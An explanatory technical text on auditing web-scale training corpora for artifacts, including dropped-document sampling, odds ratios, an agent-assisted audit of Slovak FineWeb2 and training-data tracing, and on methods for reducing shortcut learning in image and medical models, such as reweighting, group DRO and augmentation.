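Some developers publish much of this. A sample record in the *FineWeb Datasheet* gives a page's crawl snapshot and the exact second of the crawl. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus in more than 1,000 languages, drawn from almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots. When they kept one document from a group of near-copies, they recorded the size of the group, so an auditor can still distinguish a press release that ran on 200 websites from a page that appeared once.

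Auditors should check the metadata as well as the text. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, found that 40.4% of FineWeb2's Slovak documents have a language score slightly above 1, because the language-identification software adds 0.00001 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This doesn't affect the text, but it could confuse someone who treats the score as a probability. They also found 13 document identifiers that occur twice, each time with two different texts from the same archive file. A record of the parser run might have explained these duplicates.

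Dropped documents usually far outnumber kept ones. *Olmo 3* reports that filtering rules reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. Storing the other 214 billion would be expensive, but a random sample of one in 100,000 would still give more than 2 million documents to compare.

It is best to take a separate sample for each filter. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pipeline for web text, lists what each step removed from part of one Common Crawl snapshot. The table shows four of the steps, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

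| Reason for removal | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 156.4 million | 344.0 billion | about 2,200 |
| Too few words | 9.0 million | 0.5 billion | about 50 |
| Too few words containing letters | 2.4 million | 2.3 billion | about 960 |
| Too many lines ending in an ellipsis | 0.7 million | 0.6 billion | about 780 |

A single random sample of everything dropped would consist mostly of pages in other languages, which are no use for studying the quality rules.

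Some developers do not keep their raw data. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, states that "The original raw data was not kept." An outsider could rerun the filters on the public crawl, but *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* puts the cost of recreating C4 from its published scripts at thousands of dollars. The researchers therefore published three versions of C4: one with only the language filter applied (1.1 billion documents), one with every filter except the list of obscenities (395 million), and the final corpus (365 million).

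Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* repository has separate folders of removed documents. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) describes a search of these documents for text in creole languages. Most of the recovered text was in the right language or at least the right regional group, so the pipeline had discarded usable text in languages where it is scarce.

### Comparing kept and dropped documents

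Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a filter is more likely to keep pages with a copyright line. The crawl contains 1,000 pages from a news site and 1,000 from a forum, and the filter kept half of the 2,000.

| Site | Decision | Pages with the line | Pages without it | Odds of having the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Kept | 720 | 80 | 9.00 |
| News | Dropped | 160 | 40 | 4.00 |
| Forum | Kept | 40 | 160 | 0.250 |
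| Forum | Dropped | 80 | 720 | 0.111 |
| Both | Kept | 760 | 240 | 3.17 |
| Both | Dropped | 240 | 760 | 0.316 |

The odds are the number of pages with the line divided by the number without it. The odds ratio is the odds for kept pages divided by the odds for dropped pages, and it is 1 if the line is equally common in both groups. For the two sites together, the odds ratio is 3.17 / 0.316, or about 10. Within each site it is only 2.25 (9 / 4 for the news site and 0.250 / 0.111 for the forum).

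Most of the tenfold difference therefore comes from the source. The filter kept 80% of the news pages and 20% of the forum pages, and news pages usually have the line. The remaining ratio of 2.25 can't come from differences between the sites. The filter may be responding to the line itself or to something that appears with it on each site. For example, the news site's template might add the line to articles but not to lists of headlines. The auditor can test which by deleting the line from some pages and scoring them again.

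Odds ratios also work when developers have stored only a sample of the dropped pages. A random 1% sample would shrink the counts of dropped pages with and without the line by about the same factor, so the odds would barely change.

A real corpus has a huge number of sites, and the sample may include only a few pages from each. A standard method, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, combines them:

odds ratio = sum over sites of (kept with line × dropped without line / pages) ÷ sum over sites of (kept without line × dropped with line / pages)

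For the two sites in the table, this gives (28.8 + 28.8) / (12.8 + 12.8) = 2.25. If the filter kept all of a site's pages or dropped them all, that site adds zero to both sums. So the method can't separate the effect of formatting from the effect of source when a filter accepts or rejects whole sites. Medical imaging data has the same problem when each hospital supplies only one diagnosis, because differences between the images could come from the disease or the scanner.

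Two published versions of C4 differ only in whether the developers used a list of obscenities to filter documents. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English used by many Black Americans. It identified 447,032 documents before this filter and 280,604 after it. By subtraction, the classifier flagged about 0.55% of the documents the filter removed and 0.08% of those it kept, an odds ratio of about 7.

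That figure is rough because the classifier makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked samples of its results, they found features of the variety in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the classifier's confidence. The ratio also combines all sources. At least 12% of the flagged documents in the final corpus shared phrases with hip hop lyrics, and lyrics may contain the listed words more often than other writing. Comparing documents within each site would show how much of the difference comes from lyrics pages.

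Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. Eleven of the filters scored transcripts of conversations higher than both lyrics and tweets, although all three sets were meant to represent African American Language.

### Counting sites and repeated strings

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran the same sixteen analyses on ten large corpora so that the corpora could be compared directly. Their software can count and search more than 35 terabytes of data on one powerful computer. Counting every string of ten tokens exactly would take too much memory, so the software converts each string to a short code and counts the codes. Two strings occasionally get the same code, so these counts are approximate.

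*What's In My Big Data?* reports that about half the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en have exactly the same text as another document. That count includes every copy, so keeping one copy of each text would remove less than half of each corpus. In LAION-2B-en, the 1.25 billion duplicated documents fall into 342 million groups, and keeping one from each group would remove about 908 million documents, or 39% of the collection.

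The "documents" in LAION-2B-en are captions. A million of them consist of the words "Front Cover", presumably attached to pictures of many different books. Removing duplicates by caption alone would therefore discard distinct pictures as well as repeated ones.

Repeated strings and odd lengths are also a quick way to find templates:

| Corpus | What stood out | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 1.8 million copies of a notice about registering to log in | Website boilerplate |
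| C4 | The phrase "You can follow any responses to this entry through" | Website boilerplate |
| C4 | Many documents of exactly the same length | Templates, such as a phone-number lookup site's |
| The Pile | Nearly 1% of documents exactly 8,194 characters long | A collection of maths problems, cut off at that length |

The length check can catch near-copies that a search for exact duplicates misses. C4 has no exact duplicates, but pages that differ only in a phone number still have the same length.

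Counting by site can also reveal processing artifacts. In C4, the New York Times supplied the most pages, but Google's patent site supplied the most words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that more than a tenth of those patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, so many of those are probably machine translations. Some older patents had also gone through text-recognition software, which introduces spelling errors and drops words.

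Elazar and colleagues analysed only the documents in each corpus. Their counts can show that a template is common, but not whether a filter made it more common. An auditor has to run the same counts on the documents the filter removed to find that out.

### Labelling samples by hand

Counts don't measure the quality of a group of documents, so someone has to read a sample. In *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked 205 language-specific collections of text, usually reading 100 lines from each. They labelled each line as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for translated pairs, a wrong translation. Fifteen collections had no correct sentences in the sample.

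A native English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while someone unfamiliar with a language could need two hours with dictionaries and web searches.

The results also depend on how auditors average them. In OSCAR, 98.7% of sentences were correct when each language counted in proportion to its size, but only 87.2% when every language counted equally. Text in the large languages was mostly correct, so weighting by size hid the problems in the small ones. The same can happen with websites, so it is worth reporting results for groups of sites as well as for the whole corpus.

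*GlotCC* (2024) describes an audit of up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. When the auditors didn't know a language, they looked for clues such as a language code in the web address or a country's flag on the page. This is sensible for identifying a page's language. For judging quality, it is better to hide the address, because a familiar or disreputable site name could influence the label.

A random sample of the whole corpus can also miss rare problems. A sample of 300 documents should contain about 16 from a spam network that makes up 5.3% of the corpus, but it has a 55% chance of containing none if the network makes up only 0.2%. Auditors therefore need to sample within suspicious groups and mix in random documents as a control, so that the labeller can't guess which documents are suspect.

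### The Slovak FineWeb2 audit

Šuppa and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 to find the suspicious groups. The agent had eleven tools for querying the 26.5 million documents in Slovak FineWeb2. It could make unlimited counts but could read only 300 documents per run. Its instructions didn't name any type of defect. For each problem it found, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, count them, and read some to check the rule.

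Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different rules. Šuppa and colleagues then mixed documents selected by each rule with random controls, removed the web addresses, and had a native speaker label the documents. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or was unusable as text.

| What the rule selects | Share of the corpus | Defective documents, out of those labelled |
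|---|---|---|
| Content farm on two free-hosting domains | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, first rule | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam, second rule | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam, third rule | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Translated articles on addresses starting with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Random controls | – | 2 of 25 |

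The labels supported six of the seven findings, although some of the rules overlap. The content farm, which appeared in all three runs, consists of 1,408,437 machine-generated pages assembled from scraped fragments. Its pages are long, so it supplies 12.3% of the corpus's words.

The farm had passed FineWeb2's filters because its pages score highly as Slovak and no two are similar enough to count as duplicates. Šuppa and colleagues tried tighter limits on language scores and duplication, and also required three other language identifiers to agree. Of the farm's pages, 86.6% passed, compared with 52.0% of the rest of the corpus, an odds ratio of about 6. These stricter settings would raise the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. That increase would be an artifact of the filtering, but the farm's presence isn't one, because the farm really exists on the web.

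In the seventh finding, the agent concluded that a network of sites was publishing machine translations of the same Russian articles. Blinded labels couldn't test this claim. The annotator saw fluent Slovak text and judged almost all of it usable, because the guidelines allowed decent translations. The text therefore wasn't defective by the study's definition, but the agent could still have been right about its origin. An auditor looking for artifacts might want to know that 0.28% of a corpus came from one translation process.

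The labels measure precision, the share of selected documents that are defective. For the content farm rule, 14 of 19 labeled documents were defective, so its precision is probably between 51% and 88%, and the defective pages it finds probably make up between 2.7% and 4.7% of the corpus. The study didn't measure recall, the share of all such pages that the rule finds. The rule selects only two hosting domains, so it would miss any pages the same operators hosted on a third. One person did all the labeling and judged some documents before the researchers had clarified what counted as unusable.

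### Tests and cheaper alternatives

Once the rules exist, checking the corpus doesn't require an AI model. All seven rules use only stored information, such as the web address, so they run on the whole Slovak corpus in 0.7 seconds. Having the same model classify every document would cost about $12,000 to $90,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the rules' advantage, because other software had already spent time calculating the language scores and other information they use.

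Each test fails if the share of selected documents rises above 1.2 times its current value, so auditors can check a new version of the corpus automatically. However, individual crawls can differ a lot. The content farm made up 38.7% of one 2023 crawl and 0.39% of the most recent one. An auditor without crawl dates would have seen only the average of 5.32%.

A simpler method found the problems more cheaply than the agent. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a simple method and asked it to propose rules, without any tools. Picking the documents with the lowest language scores worked best. For $1.03, it produced four rules that the labels supported, while each agent run produced two or three. Random sampling produced two for $1.22. Across all runs, the agent and the simple methods each produced six supported rules.

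The agent added an exact count for each rule and explained why the filters had missed the documents. Someone comfortable with database queries could do the counting by hand, so a small team might reasonably start with the samples, which take little effort, and use an agent only if the samples reveal something puzzling.

Like Elazar and colleagues, the researchers examined only documents the pipeline had kept. The documents removed from FineWeb2 could show whether its actual filters also increased the content farm's share.

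### Tracing a model's output to its training text

An audit can also start from a trained model. If a model keeps writing the same copyright line, a developer may want to know which documents it came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all the training data of the open OLMo models, which for one of them is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in four steps:

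1. Find the longest strings in the model's response that appear word for word in the training data. An index with every possible starting point in alphabetical order makes this fast.
2. Keep the strings that are longest and have the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each string.
4. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

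The first three steps take 4.46 seconds for an average response. For most web documents, the user can also see the original URL. This lets users confirm that a line was in the training data and identify some of the sites it came from. The tool needs the complete training data, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose developer keeps that data private.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the output. The tool is also poorly suited to finding many artifacts. A matching string can't continue past a full stop or line break, so the tool can't detect a habit such as DCLM's blank lines between sentences. Because it favors strings with rare words, it may also exclude boilerplate made of common ones. And because it retrieves at most ten documents per string, a developer needs a separate corpus-wide count to find out how common a line is.

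Influence functions come closer to measuring cause and effect. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training example had been missing, without retraining the model. The calculation compares how the example and the prediction would each change the model's weights, then corrects for how sensitive the model is to weight changes in different directions. Exact calculations are impractical for large models, so researchers use approximations.

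In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained on those sentences got right, they checked whether the approximations identified the sentences as influential.

On average they did, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training examples contained the pattern. For words such as "himself", the share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

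In the model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top examples for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this error to an adjustment that gives very short texts more weight. The same adjustment could make menus and datelines look more influential than they are, so a high score for boilerplate is weak evidence that it affected the model.

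A more reliable test, which they used to check the methods, is to train a small model twice. To test a copyright line, a developer could delete it from one copy of the corpus, train on both copies and compare how often each model writes it. But removing text may have less effect than expected. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting a set of facts from Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models could apparently get many answers right from other clues, such as how often a name appeared elsewhere.

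## Removing artifacts or stopping models from using them

The best time to deal with a label-correlated artifact is during collection, because the collector can then break the correlation without knowing what the artifact is. In the two-source example, the marker would stop predicting the label if both sources supplied the same proportion of each class. When Zech and colleagues gave two hospitals equal pneumonia rates, their network did about as well at a third hospital as at those two.

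This only works if each source has both classes, and a clinic that sees only cancer patients has just one. It also doesn't remove correlations within a source. A dermatologist may supply equal numbers of photos of melanomas and harmless moles but have drawn ink around most of the melanomas.

### Reweighting and matching

Developers who can't collect more data can change how much each item counts in training. To make label and source independent, they give each item this weight:

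weight = (share of items from its source × share of items with its label) / share of items with both

In the two-source example, half the items come from A, half are positive, and 45% are positives from A, so A's positives get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56. A's negatives are 5% of the items and get a weight of 0.25 / 0.05, or 5.

| Group | Items | Marked | Weight | Items after weighting | Marked after weighting |
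|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 900 | 720 | 0.56 | 500 | 400 |
| A, negative | 100 | 80 | 5 | 500 | 400 |
| B, positive | 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 25 |
| B, negative | 900 | 45 | 0.56 | 500 | 25 |

The marker now appears on 42.5% of both positives and negatives, so its AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.5 and the marker rule is right half the time.

The cost is that 200 items now carry half the total weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give equally precise averages:

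effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here, the effective sample size after weighting is 2,000² / 5,556, or 720 items. Matching, which discards items until the four groups are equal, keeps only 400. Both methods quickly lose more data as the sources' label proportions diverge. If A were 99% positive and B 1%, weighting would give an effective sample size of 79. If each source supplied only one class, two of the groups would be empty and weighting could not balance them.

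In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), Müller and Berens tested a version of reweighting that repeats items from the scarce groups. They selected chest X-rays so that 95% of the training images paired one sex with fluid around the lung and the other with none. They did the same with eye scans, using a filter that imitates scanner noise. They then tested the networks on images where the correlation was reversed.

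| Training method | AUC, X-rays, original test set | AUC, X-rays, correlation reversed | AUC, eye scans, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Separation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The separation penalty divides the network's output into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalises statistical dependence between them. On the X-rays, rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It removes most of the benefit of using a shortcut but not the information itself, so a simple classifier could still identify a patient's sex from the diagnosis part 67% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 85% after standard training and 54% with both methods.

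Müller and Berens had a label for the shortcut on every image and had created the strong correlation themselves. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, none of the methods helped much until the correlation exceeded 85%.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

Splitting training and test data by source gives a more realistic estimate of how well a model will do elsewhere, though it doesn't remove the artifact. Howard and colleagues did this for the tissue slides in TCGA, which show clear traces of the institution that submitted them. They divided the institutions into three groups, then trained on two and tested on the third, in rotation.

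Dividing institutions at random could leave one group with hardly any positive cases, so the researchers used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to make the proportion of positives as equal as possible across groups. For 32 of the 58 characteristics, the balance was as good as in an ordinary split. The seven clearly unbalanced splits were all in colorectal cancer, where fewer institutions had contributed. For one tumour characteristic, one group held over three-quarters of the patients.

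Estimated AUC fell by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. It fell for 51 of the 56 characteristics that models could predict with an ordinary split.

Pathologists' usual remedy is colour normalisation, which adjusts slides to have similar colours. Howard and colleagues found that it made some colour statistics more alike but had little effect on texture, the relationship between the brightness of neighbouring pixels. After normalisation, breast cancer slides from different institutions still differed more in texture than in any colour statistic. Texture also reflects the biology of the tumour, so removing differences in texture would discard medical evidence.

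Normalisation still seems worth doing. Without it, 36% of the predictable characteristics became undetectable when the institutions were separate, compared with 18% to 27% with normalisation or random colour changes during training.

### Cropping, masking and filtering

Editing works best on an artifact with a definite location. For the Adelaide hip fracture model, for example, cropping each X-ray to the joint removed the markers near the edge. Editing works poorly on traces that cover the whole item. Resizing didn't hide the differences between normal and suspicious mammograms in KAU-BCMD, and web corpora were still recognisable after their formatting was removed.

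Developers can also drop the affected items. Lin and colleagues built a subset of LAION-2B without visible text in four steps:

1. They removed every image in which text-recognition software found writing, which was more than half of them.
2. They kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3.
3. They kept images that scored above 0.45 on a measure of visual appeal.
4. They removed duplicates among similar images.

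This left 107 million of nearly 2 billion pairs. The order makes sense, because a caption can't get a higher CLIP score by repeating text that isn't in the image. But the software misses some text, and the second step probably favours the images that contain it.

The researchers trained a CLIP model on this subset and compared it with others. The text-matching score comes from their test with words printed on blank images.

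| Training data | Text-matching score | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 million pairs without detected text | 0.163 | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.317 | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| LAION-2B | 0.368 | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| 128 million unfiltered web pairs | 0.268 | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs | 0.338 | 45.9% | 43.7% |

The filter roughly halved the text-matching score compared with OpenAI's model. The table doesn't isolate the effect of removing text on accuracy, because the datasets also differ in size and in other filters. A fairer test trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on two sets of 12 million LAION-2B pairs. The model reached 40.9% on ImageNet when trained on images without text and 36.0% when trained on a random selection.

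Removing images that contain text leaves a model bad at reading. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP on 3 million image-caption pairs whose images contained no text, then tested it on captions that often depend on writing in the image. It found the right image for a caption 31.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% when trained on randomly selected pairs.

### Group-based training and the second shortcut

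Other methods leave the images alone and change how the model learns from them. Many start by sorting items into groups, one for each combination of label and artifact, such as "positive and marked". Three common ones are:

- **Subsampling** discards items until all groups are the same size.
- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to the groups on which the model has recently made the largest errors.
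- **Deep feature reweighting** trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal groups. It assumes that the network has already learned the relevant features but gives the artifact too much weight.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the data contain two shortcuts and the developer knows about only one. They pasted pictures of city cars and country cars onto backgrounds and added an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to each image. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when one or both did not match.

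| Method | Shortcuts with labels | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
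| Subsampling | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Correcting one shortcut made the other worse every time. With subsampling by object, the loss from an unusual background almost quadrupled. This makes sense because a model that can no longer use the object can still use the background, which matches the label 95% of the time. Deep feature reweighting had a similar but weaker effect.

Labeling both shortcuts solved most of the problem but left subsampling with little data. The rarest combination made up 0.25% of each type of car, so making the groups equal in size would leave about 1% of the images. Accuracy on images with the usual mix of backgrounds and objects fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, make the same objection to deep feature reweighting, which degrades sharply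 when several correlations split the data into ever smaller groups.

### Watermark augmentation and Last Layer Ensemble

ImageNet has no labels for watermarks, so Li and colleagues edited the training images instead. Watermark augmentation adds the watermark to random images from every category, so that it no longer predicts the carton label. They used similar methods to vary texture and background, and retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50.

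These edits can interfere with one another. For example, repainting an image in a different style can leave the watermark as its clearest feature. Last Layer Ensemble therefore trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, plus one for unedited images. A small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows, and the model uses that estimate to weight the last layers' scores.

| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | Change with watermark (points) | Change on cartons (points) | Change with altered texture (points) | Change with mismatched background (points) |
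|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Watermark augmentation | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Watermark augmentation removed more than three-quarters of the loss while barely reducing ordinary accuracy. Last Layer Ensemble did no better against the watermark overall, but it reduced all three kinds of reliance at the same time.

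The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is much weaker here than in the car experiment. There are 50 validation images of cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images. The background figures differ by half a point or less.

Bykov and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for developers who reuse an ImageNet network on a new task. They ranked the outputs of DenseNet-161's second-to-last layer by how well each one distinguished pictures with added Chinese characters from the originals. They then left out the most sensitive outputs when training a new last layer on Caltech-256. Leaving out the top 0.5% of all the outputs significantly reduced the new model's sensitivity to the characters, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

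This method needs no group labels, only a way to add the artifact to some pictures. But the researchers tested it on one network and one new task, and didn't report how many wrong answers it prevented.

### Retraining pathology models

The most encouraging results on naturally occurring artifacts come from pathology. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from the company Waiv, reports that retraining ten models to ignore differences in scanners and stains raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. (This benchmark's scores aren't comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues.)

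The researchers clustered images from five Dutch centres using the output of one model, Phikon-v2. Before retraining, the clusters partly matched the centres and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. After retraining, they matched the presence of cancer and were unrelated to the centre. None of the five centres had supplied images for the retraining, so the model had not simply learned to ignore those particular hospitals.

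Performance on medical tasks mostly improved too. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The original Phikon still had the lowest average robustness index after retraining, at 0.63, and its index on the Dutch slides was only 0.24.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) similarly reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 on the same index for every model tested, with many ending near 0.9. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at grouping TCGA images by tissue class.

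Both teams knew which kinds of artifact to target, so the fact that their methods worked at new hospitals doesn't mean they would work on an artifact nobody had thought of.

### When nobody knows the artifact

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats its mistakes as examples that lack the shortcut, and gives them more weight in a second round. In the car experiment by Li and colleagues, the result depended on when the first round stopped. After one pass through the data, the model relied mainly on the background, so the method weakened that shortcut and strengthened the object shortcut. Stopping after two passes had the opposite effect. On ImageNet, the method didn't reduce the loss from watermarks.

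Heatmap clustering, the method that exposed the copyright mark on PASCAL VOC's horses, is another way to infer groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several corrections using either the true groups or groups found by clustering. Two of their five datasets are medical:

- Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. The researchers used two, whose slides look pinker or more purple, and selected images to strengthen the link between hospital and cancer. In the "strong" version, 98% of healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of cancer from the other. In the "weaker" version, healthy tissue came equally from both.
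- The other dataset shows ovarian follicles, whose size correlates with their stage of growth. This is a real association, not an artifact.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, in percent. A dash means that clustering produced no usable groups.

| Dataset | No correction | Deep feature reweighting, true groups | Deep feature reweighting, inferred groups | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, inferred groups |
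|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, strong | 55.3 | 63.2 | – | 72.6 | – |
| Camelyon17, weaker | 75.4 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 73.5 |

With inferred groups, these two methods kept only 15% to 35% of their gains. The exact figures are uncertain because the follicle test set has only about 150 images, and the rarest Camelyon17 groups each had only two images for choosing the best version of a model. Clustering failed altogether on four of the nine dataset versions. Even where it worked, the researchers usually had to pick the clusters by hand, already knowing what to look for.

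Delzer and Bender also tested a method that doesn't need groups. It edits each image until the model's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This raised accuracy to 78.7% on the strong version of Camelyon17 and 83.9% on the follicles, but made no difference on the weaker version. The "expert" was a model trained on data with equal groups, so the experiment still required knowing the groups.

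In one Camelyon17 test, clustering found an artifact that the researchers had not planned to study. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all of these images showed healthy tissue. The clusters separated images with the bar from those without it but did not reflect the difference in colour, which was the main shortcut. Correcting only for the bar would have left the colour shortcut in place, and the car experiment suggests that the model might then have relied on it even more.
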